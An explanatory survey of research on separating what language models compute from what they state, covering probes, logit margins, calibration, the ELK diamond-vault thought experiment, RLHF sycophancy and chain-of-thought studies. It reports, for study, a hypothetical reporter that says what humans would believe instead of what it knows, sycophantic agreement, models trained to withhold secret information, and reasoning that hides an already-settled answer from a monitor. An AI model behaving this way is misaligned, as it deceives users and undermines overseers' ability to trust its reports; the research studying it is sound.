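# Separating what a language model knows from what it says

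## Why a model's answers may not report what it has computed

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its reply to a question, called its *stated output*, can omit or contradict information contained in the intermediate results it calculated to produce that reply. Most users judge what a model knows by its stated output, so they can miss this information, which researchers call *latent knowledge*. An *elicitation method* is any procedure for finding latent knowledge, whether by asking the model, reading the numbers it computes along the way, or changing those numbers to see what happens. Experimenters compare models' replies with their internal calculations, while theorists study how to train a system to report what it knows when nobody can check the report, a problem that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, set out in 2021.

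### From prompt to reply

A model first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called the MLP transforms the result. Each component adds its output to the existing vector, so if the MLP receives the vector h, the vector becomes h + MLP(h). *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) therefore describes the vector as a running sum, and what one layer adds carries forward to later layers. These vectors are called the model's *activations*. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token prompt produces more than a million numbers before the first word of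 a reply.

After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into one score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. It uses the last position because attention only runs backwards, so no other position has access to the whole prompt. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. A token scoring three points above another is therefore about twenty times as likely. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text, so an unlucky early word becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

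The model doesn't look up a belief and report it at any step in this loop. Its reply tends to reflect what training rewarded. In pretraining, the model is trained on a huge amount of text and scores better the more probability it gives to the token that actually came next. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant. In one common method, people compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a *reward model*, a second network that predicts how much people will like a response. They then adjust the language model to earn high reward without straying too far from its pretrained behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this method, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Pretraining thus rewards likely text, post-training rewards text that people approve of, and neither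 stage scores the model's activations.

### Probes, margins, AUC and steering

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 1,200 logic exercises. Each exercise listed premises and a conclusion, and the model had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

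A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's activations. The researchers trained one to predict whether a conclusion was valid from the activations at a single layer, using 29 of the 30 logical patterns in the data, and tested it on the pattern left out. The probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions very well, although the model's own replies did not distinguish them at all.

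The *logit margin* is the model's score for one answer token minus its score for the other. If YES scores 7 and NO scores 4, the margin is 3. If only those two answers are allowed and the model picks the one with the higher score, it outputs YES whenever the margin is above zero, so zero is its *decision threshold*.

*AUC* is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. The AUC is 1 because both valid cases outrank both invalid ones, but a model with its threshold at zero outputs YES for all four and gets half of them wrong. Similarly, in the experiment, the margin had an AUC of 0.887 and the probe 0.964, but every margin was on the YES side of zero.

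Only part of the probe's success in those figures comes from anything like checking the logic. Some invalid conclusions sound odd even to a reader who has not seen the premises, and a probe on activations from the conclusion alone still reached 0.817.

*Steering* means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. A researcher can build the vector by averaging the activations over texts that express a concept and subtracting the average over texts that don't. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives the example of a "joy" vector, which makes joyful output more frequent as its strength increases, along an S-shaped curve. Steering gives evidence about whether changing the activations changes what the model does, while a probe shows only that information is present in a readable form.

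### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that controls the machinery in a vault containing a diamond and many sensors. The AI does not talk at first. Its core is a *predictor*, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The AI searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to human judges. The judges rely on the footage because many of the sequences are far too complicated for them to follow.

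Some action sequences produce excellent pictures because they interfere with the camera. The judges see a diamond on its pedestal when the diamond is gone. But the predictor must have computed more than the picture. If it correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a thief is about to put a fake image in front of it, then its calculation must include the fake image somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose attaching a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

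Humans can supply reliable answers for training the reporter only in situations they understand. The plan is to train it on those situations and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones, but two very different reporters would pass that training.

The *direct translator* reads the predictor's state and puts it into human terms. The predictor might record what occupies each point in space, rather than have a single variable for where the diamond is. The direct translator would then search these points for the diamond and output "in the vault" or "out of the country".

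The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted footage, and outputs that conclusion. It does not use anything else in the predictor's state.

| Situation | Where the diamond is | What a human concludes | Training label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneventful night | On the pedestal | On the pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
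| Clumsy theft in full view | Gone | Gone | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a flawless fake image | Gone | On the pedestal | None | No | Yes |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its errors on labelled cases, but neither reporter makes errors on the top two rows. The bottom row would separate them, but it has no label because the fake image fools the people who would label it. If they labelled it anyway, they would write "Yes", and the human simulator would score *better* than the honest reporter. Extra cameras and more attentive judges move some situations from the bottom row into the rows above, but they don't help with situations the judges still can't understand.

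*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) argues that the human simulator is unreliable because the reporter reasons by itself instead of reading the predictor. Its skill at human-level questions therefore gives no reason to expect correct answers to harder ones. The argument doesn't assume that the reporter intends to deceive, and the paper disputes the view that the human simulator is a liar.

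There is a decent case that training would find the direct translator anyway, since the predictor has already computed the result and looking it up seems simpler than modelling an entire human observer. Christiano and colleagues take this seriously, but reply that the human simulator becomes the simpler of the two once the predictor is large enough. The translator's complexity can grow as predictors grow and represent the world in less familiar ways, while the simulator's depends on how complicated people's picture of the world is, which stays the same. Nobody has shown whether present models have reached the size at which the simulator is simpler. In their 2021 argument, Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for any possible situation in which a training method fails, so they conclude that the human simulator could emerge but do not estimate how often it would.

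### A proposed fix, and how it fails

In the January and February after the report came out, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* sorts most of the proposals by the counterexample that defeats them.

The footage can be identical whether the diamond is safe or has been stolen by a thief who hacked the camera. The human simulator must give the same answers in both cases because it works from the footage, but the direct translator's answers differ. This suggests a training bonus for reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

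The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random number. It first works out, as a person would, which situations are compatible with the footage and how likely each one is. It might conclude that the diamond is very probably safe, with a small chance of some kind of trickery. It then uses the digits of the predictor's state to draw one of these situations, and answers every question as if that situation were the real one. Its answers vary with the state, so they earn the bonus, but they are unrelated to where the diamond is. Wherever simulating a human is much easier than translating, this scheme is also easier than translating.

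A popular fix was to reward answers that help another AI, for example to guess the predictor's activations. Random answers would help little with this. But a reporter could still encode information for the other AI in its wording, or in its answers about things no human can check, such as events on the far side of the moon. The Center was less sure that the harder versions of this counterexample would work, and gave prizes to proposals that only those versions could defeat.

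Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since turned the core of the argument into theorems. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it gives the value the system considers most probable. Their example is a model that labels computer code as correct or faulty, with a human engineer grading the labels. If the engineer makes mistakes in a pattern the model can learn, then every model that performs optimally under all conditions predicts the engineer's verdict. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some on trickier code, training may still produce a model that predicts the engineer. The title overstates the result, because the second theorem covers only training methods that don't favor any of the models that perform optimally in training over the others, and it shows only that such a method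 *may* go wrong. It doesn't cover methods that examine activations and favor one kind of internal computation over another, which is a good reason to look inside models.

Researchers are also still working on the training signal. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells the model how good the oversight behind each training example is, over a range of quality, and at deployment asks for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The Alignment Research Center had already discussed a closely related idea among the prize entries. It worried that the model would learn how the training data arose at each level of oversight, which gives no guidance about an ideal evaluator because none of the data came from one.

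### Why a language model's output and its knowledge may part

A chat model has no separate predictor and reporter, but the same difficulty arises. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes an imaginary model that always outputs whatever its questioner is most likely to believe. If asked whether it is now completely honest, the model answers yes, as an honest model would. In practice, a model's output can differ from what it knows for at least four reasons, which need different remedies.

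The step that turns what a model has computed into an answer may be faulty, as it was in the model that answered YES 1,200 times. Its margins ranked the conclusions well, but they lay so far above zero (by 4.6 standard deviations on average) that it never answered NO. When Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold, a change to one number, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mostly because it shifted the margins back towards zero. The version of the model from before post-training already leaned heavily towards YES, so training on human approval did not create the fault. A larger model from the same family, with 8 billion parameters, had its threshold in the right place but gave neither a YES nor a NO in 113 of its 1,200 free-form replies.

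A model may also imitate human errors. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text, and people write many false things. If most texts that raise a question answer it wrongly, a model scores better by giving the wrong answer, even if its activations also distinguish the right one. The human simulator is an extreme case of the same failure. Christiano and colleagues raised the possibility in 2021 that, as language models improve, it will become less clear whether they are explaining their own beliefs or predicting what a human would say.

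Training a model for approval also pushes it to say what pleases. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is how strongly training favours higher rewards, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Agreement with a user's false belief therefore rises most when the model was undecided to begin with. If the reward for agreeing is one point higher than the reward for correcting the user, and β is 1, a model that originally agreed half the time would agree 73% of the time after training. A model that originally agreed only 1% of the time would rise to just under 3%.

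Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or challenges a first reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing responses earned a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Selecting high-reward responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, so human approval favoured the truth more often than not. The responses came from models instructed to agree or to correct, so they are a somewhat artificial sample.

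Finally, a model may withhold information it has. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information without stating it.

A wrong YES looks the same from the outside in all these cases, and also when the model has worked out nothing. Villuri and colleagues gave their smallest model a second task, which was to follow an ant's moves across a grid and check its final position. The model again answered YES every time. On the longer paths, the margin's AUC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, barely better than guessing, so there was almost no verdict for any method to recover.

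Telling these cases apart requires an elicitation method, and each method relies on a different idea of knowledge. Under prompting, a model counts as knowing whatever it will state under some wording of the question. Under output probabilities, it counts as knowing a fact if it scores true answers above false ones, and under probing, if a simple classifier can decode the fact from its activations. Contrast-consistent search finds a probe without labelled examples by looking for verdicts that flip when the answer flips. In steering, information counts only if altering it changes the output. Tests across many tasks look for information that affects the model's behavior even where no question mentions it. Christiano and colleagues required several things, including a feature of the computation that tracks the fact and helps cause the model's success. They offered this as strong evidence of knowledge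 and declined to give a formal definition.

The choice of measure matters even for the model that always says YES. Its replies show no knowledge of which conclusions follow, its margins show a fair amount, and the probe shows somewhat more. Villuri and colleagues did not steer the model, so it is still unknown whether the model uses what the probe reads.

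## Knowledge measured by asking: prompts, reasoning and output probabilities

Researchers usually test what a language model knows by asking it questions and crediting it with knowing whatever it answers correctly. Anyone who can query the model can use this method, since it needs no access to activations. But the same model can get the same fact right or wrong depending on how the question is asked.

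An examiner can test whether a model knows who the first president of the United States was in several ways, which often give different results. They can ask directly and mark the reply, or ask whether it was George Washington. They can ask for an answer and a percentage confidence in it. They can start the prompt with several solved questions of the same kind, which researchers call *few-shot* prompting (*zero-shot* prompting gives no examples). Or they can ignore the reply and read off the probability that the model assigns to the words "George Washington".

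### Asking a model to judge its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried most of these methods on Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They focused mainly on *calibration*. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right, and likewise for every other percentage. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model was well calibrated, even on questions written to invite common misconceptions. Larger models were better calibrated, and including five worked examples in the prompt improved calibration further.

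When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. The model chose the new option far too rarely, and 20 worked examples didn't help. A model can pick the best of several listed answers just by comparing them, but to pick "none of the above" it has to judge that each of the others is wrong, which is closer to what people usually mean by knowing the answer.

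For open-ended questions, Kadavath and colleagues used a method called *P(True)*. The model answers a question, then is shown the question and its answer and asked whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability it gives to "True". Without worked examples, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding examples made it much better calibrated but barely improved how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them improved its judgments, at least for short answers. Models of every size were also better at judging answers written by smaller models, perhaps because a model's own mistakes tend to be answers it rates as plausible.

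The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly, a prediction they called *P(IK)*, for "I know". To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each question and counted how many were right. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions had an AUC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a task that asks for the last word of a passage. Adding that task and two others to the training raised its AUC on the last-word task to 0.853. Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that a model could achieve even the high scores by learning which questions are hard for everyone, rather than which ones it can answer itself. When they compared two models of similar ability, each was only somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

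Training on human approval made the models' probabilities far too extreme, but a simple correction largely repaired them in three tests. The correction divides every logit by a number called the *temperature* before softmax turns the logits into probabilities. At the temperature used, 2.5, a lead of 3 between two logits shrinks to 1.2, so the favoured token goes from twenty times as likely as its rival to about three times as likely. This doesn't change the order of the answers, so in those tests the training had mostly distorted how strongly the model preferred its answers.

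### Reading the probabilities directly

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared two ways of testing what a model knows about grammar and word meaning: measuring its output probabilities directly and asking it questions. To find out whether a model has learned that plural subjects take plural verbs, a researcher can give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The researcher can also quote those words inside a question and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both times. The question therefore tests both whether the model has learned the rule and whether it can report what the rule implies.

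They ran six models, from an 80-million-parameter model to versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on four tasks. One task was to choose between sentences such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Reading the models' probabilities directly nearly always gave the best scores. Asking about two sentences side by side worked better than asking about each one alone. The further a task and its wording moved from plain word prediction, the less a model's answers agreed with its probabilities.

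Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure under prompting does not prove that it lacks the knowledge being tested. They compare what a model knows and how it responds to prompts with linguists' distinction between *competence*, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and *performance*, how well the speaker uses it on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir had rejected this distinction for language models because people can correct their mistakes given more time, whereas extra time does not improve a model's next-word probabilities. Hu and Levy reply that these probabilities are the natural candidate for competence, and that a model's response to a prompt is performance.

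Their case is strongest for word prediction, where the direct measurement is correct by definition. It is weaker for facts, because a sentence's probability depends on its length, its wording and how often people write it, as well as on whether it is true. Their experiments also used only three styles of question, no worked examples and models that are now old. In addition, the direct measurement is not always available. OpenAI, for example, stopped letting users obtain the probability of any token they chose from one of its GPT-3.5 models.

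Even with full access to a model, an answer has no single probability, because its probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, had five open models answer questions from four datasets and state how likely each answer was to be right. They then kept the answers fixed, varied the text before them, and computed a *token score* for each answer by averaging the probabilities of its tokens. The token score had an average AUC of 0.568 after the bare question, hardly better than guessing, and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The models' stated confidence had an AUC of 0.702, better than the first token score but worse than the second.

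The average token score also rose, from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the original prompt. The models therefore looked underconfident after the bare question and overconfident after the original prompt, although the answers had not changed. Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction. Adding a request for a short answer, with no mention of confidence, was enough to remove the advantage of stated confidence. One likely reason is that a chat model often replies to a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a one-word answer improbable whether or not it is right.

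This partly explains why studies disagree about which kind of confidence to trust. In preliminary tests for *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) found that probabilities were consistently better calibrated than stated confidence. They mainly used multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single letter, so differences in wording can't affect its probability.

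### Asking a model how sure it is

A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open chat models on answers to multiple-choice questions, presenting each answer both as the model's own earlier reply and as part of the user's message. P(True) was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. Confidence stated as a percentage was 18.1 points higher, and confidence rated on a scale from "very low" to "very high" was 26.8 points higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 8 to 22 points.

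In their main test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of four answer options in turn as the model's own, including those it would never have picked. Only one option can be right, so the model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. It added up to between roughly 200% and 315%, depending on the method. The overconfidence is therefore partly a tendency to favour whatever answer the conversation attributes to the model. The sycophancy that Shapira and colleagues studied would instead bias the model towards what the user said. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduces the overconfidence and needs no retraining.

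In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) altered and blocked models' activations to study where stated confidence comes from. They found evidence that models form the estimate while they answer, store it at the position just after the answer, and retrieve it when prompted for a number. The stored information explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. A stated confidence of 80% therefore reflects more than the model's token probabilities, and the two measures can differ without either being a mistake.

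A model's stated confidence tends to be better at ranking cases than at giving their actual chances. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave a probability of success for each before attempting them. The researchers excluded conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's probabilities for these averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions. It found nine, with machine-checked proofs. Assigning every conjecture a 50% chance would have been more accurate by squared error, the usual measure.

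But the probabilities had an AUC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given 75% or more, and only five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would do well to follow the ranking and ignore the probabilities themselves. The AUC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, and several of them rest on shared arguments. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that the confidence of models that carry out tasks is useful for ranking but should be recalibrated before anyone reads it as a probability.

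The gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy depends heavily on the task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence when answering questions as an agent and was right about 82% of the time. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the same model's average confidence in telling AI-generated portraits from real ones was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, while other models were overconfident by up to 29 points.

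Better models are not reliably better at judging whether their own answers are correct. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) compared five models, from about 3 billion parameters up to GPT-4.1, and found that their ability to rank their own answers did not depend systematically on size. However, Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that this ability improved with size in almost every case.

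### A threshold in the wrong place

A score that ranks well but is too high or too low overall does more harm when the model has to turn it into a yes or a no. In an invented example, a model judges six conclusions, three valid and three invalid, and answers YES whenever its logit margin is above the decision threshold.

| Conclusion (invented) | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 4.5 |
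|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 6.0 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 5.5 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 5.2 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 3.9 | YES | NO |
| Invalid | 3.1 | YES | NO |
| Invalid | 2.8 | YES | NO |

The ranking is perfect, but with the threshold at zero the model gets half of its answers wrong. Any threshold between 3.9 and 5.2, such as 4.5, makes every answer correct. Someone who knew only that half the conclusions were valid could find such a threshold without labels by taking the median margin, 4.55. Dividing the margins by a temperature, such as 2.5, would not help because all six would stay above zero.

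The 0.6-billion-parameter model that Villuri and colleagues tested made much the same mistake, answering YES to all 1,200 exercises. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions that the researchers generated with fixed rules, and it kept answering YES when they changed the order of the options. When they negated the question, which reversed every correct answer, accuracy fell to 38%. Most of the model's few NO answers were to invalid conclusions, for which the correct answer was now YES.

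The researchers tested the repair that raised accuracy to 81% by choosing the threshold using 29 of the 30 logical patterns and applying it to the one left out, repeating this for each pattern. Setting the threshold at the median margin, which needs no labels, worked equally well.

Four worked examples in the prompt did about as well, mostly because they moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero. The margin's AUC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the model could already rank the conclusions nearly as well without the examples. Someone who saw only the replies might wrongly conclude that the examples had taught the model some logic.

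Villuri and colleagues also varied the prompts' phrasing, answer words and option order on five models from three families. Across 90 of these combinations, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from the threshold (a rank correlation of −0.93), and it was no better than chance once the average was more than about two standard deviations away. The ranking changed much less, so for these tasks most of what people call *prompt sensitivity* was the margins shifting up or down together. The repair is specific to each prompt, since a threshold fitted to one phrasing gave only 63% to 83% accuracy on others.

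Another 30 combinations used arbitrary letters, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. On these, the margins of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC as low as 0.03, which means they ranked valid and invalid conclusions almost perfectly in reverse. The model had separated the two kinds of conclusion but swapped the letters, and changing the threshold can't correct that.

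### Telling a bad threshold from a missing verdict

A model that always answers YES may have a bad threshold, or it may have no useful information to base its answers on. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases by comparing the margin with a probe.

| Case | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What would repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold |
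| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | A method that uses activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither, since the probe finds no verdict to recover |

"Concealed" here means that the activations contain a verdict that the output probabilities do not reflect, which is close to what other researchers call *hidden knowledge*. It does not imply any intention to hide. "Absent" means only that a simple probe finds nothing at any layer before the model replies. A more complex probe, or more time to reason, might still produce the answer.

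The 0.6-billion-parameter model was mostly miscalibrated on the logic exercises. The probe beat the margin by 0.076, but that comparison overstates how well the probe detects logical validity, since some invalid conclusions sound odd even without their premises. Negated conclusions were especially easy to spot this way, and a probe on activations from the conclusion alone reached an AUC of 0.933 on them. The better evidence comes from invalid conclusions that use the same words as the valid ones but swap who does what. On these, the conclusion-only probe fell to 0.592, while the probe on the full exercise reached 0.915.

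The task of checking an ant's final position on a grid has no odd-sounding conclusions, because every false position is the true endpoint of some other path of the same length. A probe given only the proposed position scored exactly 0.500. On paths of four to six moves, the margin and the full probe scored little higher, so the comparison correctly showed that there was almost no signal to detect.

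On paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704. Most of the signal that the probe found was missing from the margin, so a better threshold could have recovered only a little of it. This result fits the researchers' overall conclusion, that most hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities but hidden by a bad threshold, less well than the logic exercises do. Output probabilities may miss exactly those verdicts that a model has only partly formed, although one small model on one task is weak evidence for that.

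In larger models the probe had little left to add on the logic exercises.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when only YES and NO are allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

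The score for free replies dropped at 8 billion parameters because 113 replies contained neither YES nor NO, so scoring only the free replies would rank the 8-billion-parameter model below the smaller one. The probe's advantage in the larger models is small but probably real. On the 82 exercises that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, a probe trained on other logical patterns gave the right verdict 63% of the time. Both scores are close to their maximum of 1, which leaves little room for a gap, and harder exercises might widen it again.

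Many studies let a model answer freely, have someone mark the answers, and train a probe to predict from the activations which ones are correct. Villuri and colleagues' most awkward finding for these studies is that a classifier using only ten surface features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness, can predict correctness better than a probe. When the models wrote their own conclusions and two other language models marked them, the surface classifier scored 0.947 on the 4-billion-parameter model's answers and the probe scored 0.818. The surface features worked so well because these models usually failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot.

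Poor marking was a further problem. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right keywords, so the probes were partly predicting its length and wording. Even before the model had written anything, four measures of the exercise's difficulty, including the number of premises, predicted correctness better than every probe. Kadavath and colleagues had raised the same worry about P(IK), that a predictor may learn which questions are hard. The activations may still contain knowledge of correctness, but a probe's success in this set-up doesn't establish that they do. Villuri and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the reply to a single word and comparing every probe with the margin.

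Their results cover synthetic exercises in English and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Nobody knows whether the margin would recover as much in much larger models or on questions about the real world, where correct answers are less clear-cut.

### Whether written reasoning reveals an answer or produces one

An examiner can also let a model reason in writing before it answers. When the 0.6-billion-parameter model could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, its accuracy on the logic exercises rose to 90.2%. Moving the threshold could raise accuracy only to 81%, so the reasoning did more than shift the margins. The probe had reached almost the same accuracy, 89.8%, from activations before any reasoning. The reasoning may have helped the model state a verdict it had already computed, or the model may have used the reasoning to compute the verdict afresh. The researchers did not determine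 which.

In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when a model settles on an answer. They asked a 4-billion-parameter model whether the sum of four numbers was even, and told it to reply in five lines with the verdict at the end. At each token, they computed the probability that the model would continue with a "yes" verdict and the probability that it would continue with a "no" verdict. They counted the model as committed from the first token at which its eventual answer had a probability of at least 88% and after which that answer never became less likely than the other.

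The model's answer settled an average of 17 tokens before the verdict appeared, and 31 tokens before it on a task that compared two sums. This gap depended on the layout of the reply, and fell to between 3.5 and 14 tokens with stricter templates. On the even-or-odd task, replies using those templates reached the verdict at about the 43rd token, so the answer settled at about the 39th, after most of the text.

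A model can also commit to an answer early without knowing the right one. On the task that compared sums, the model sometimes committed to a wrong answer, on average 19 tokens before writing it. Strong early preferences also often reversed. On the even-or-odd task, a rule that predicted the final answer from the first strong and steady preference was right only 52% of the time, about the same as chance. Zhang and colleagues can therefore tell when the answer settled only by looking back over the finished reply.

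In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied much longer reasoning in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They cut the reasoning off at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. A probe predicted it from the activations up to the cut. In *forced answering*, the researchers made the model choose an answer at once. A *monitor*, a separate language model, read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

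On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mainly test recall, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the monitor changed as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so part of that model's reasoning lagged behind its activations even on the harder science questions.

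Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions *performative*, because it reads like deliberation even though the answer is already fixed. For example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall a historical term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one option stayed above 90% throughout. They don't suggest that the model means to mislead. Its training rewarded correct final answers, which doesn't encourage a model to reveal its answer as soon as it has one.

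Calling the reasoning "performative" may still be an overstatement. A person who checks a sum usually ends up with the answer they started with, but the check could have changed it. The monitor's allowed outputs also included that the text had not reached a conclusion, so it would lag behind the probe on any reasoning that goes through the options before choosing one, including reasoning that affects the answer.

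Some of the reasoning does seem to matter. Backtracking, sudden realisations and second thoughts were about half as common per step when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. On a question about Python, the probe at first predicted the answer that was right for Python 2. It changed its prediction at about the point where the model wrote that the question was about Python 3. Across all the questions, however, second thoughts in the text did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

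The amount of reasoning a question needs also depends on the model. On the same recall questions, smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 settled on their answers later, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, began close to chance. Asking for an immediate answer will therefore miss little of what the largest model can answer about history, but may suggest that the smallest knows almost nothing. On graduate-level science, it would miss answers that even the largest model can give only after working them out in writing.

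## Knowledge measured by probes trained on labelled statements

Replies and output probabilities both come from the last step of a model's computation. Probing uses the activations before that step and a broader definition of knowledge, under which a model knows whatever a simple classifier can decode from its activations. This can include things the model would not state under any wording of a question. But a classifier can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the model knows, and since 2023 researchers have mostly argued about what truth probes detect.

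### Fitting a truth probe

A researcher first collects statements that are indisputably true or false, in roughly equal numbers. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built most of theirs from tables of facts. For example, the row for hydrogen gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and taking a number from another row gives the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their 6,084 statements cover cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts.

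The researcher then runs each statement through the model and records the activations at one layer and one token. This is usually the last token, because it is the only one whose activations can depend on the whole statement. Some researchers try several layers and keep the one that works best. Others pick the layer where the activations for true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

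Each statement now has a vector of activations, h, and a label, y, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The most common probe is *logistic regression*, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, first subtract the average activations of the training statements, μ, and then compute

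p(y = 1) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is the list of weights. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a total of 1.5 gives 82%, and a total of −1.5 gives 18%. Training adjusts w until true statements tend to get high probabilities and false ones low. Researchers call the direction of w in the space of activations a *truth direction*. The further a statement's activations lie along it, the higher the statement's probability.

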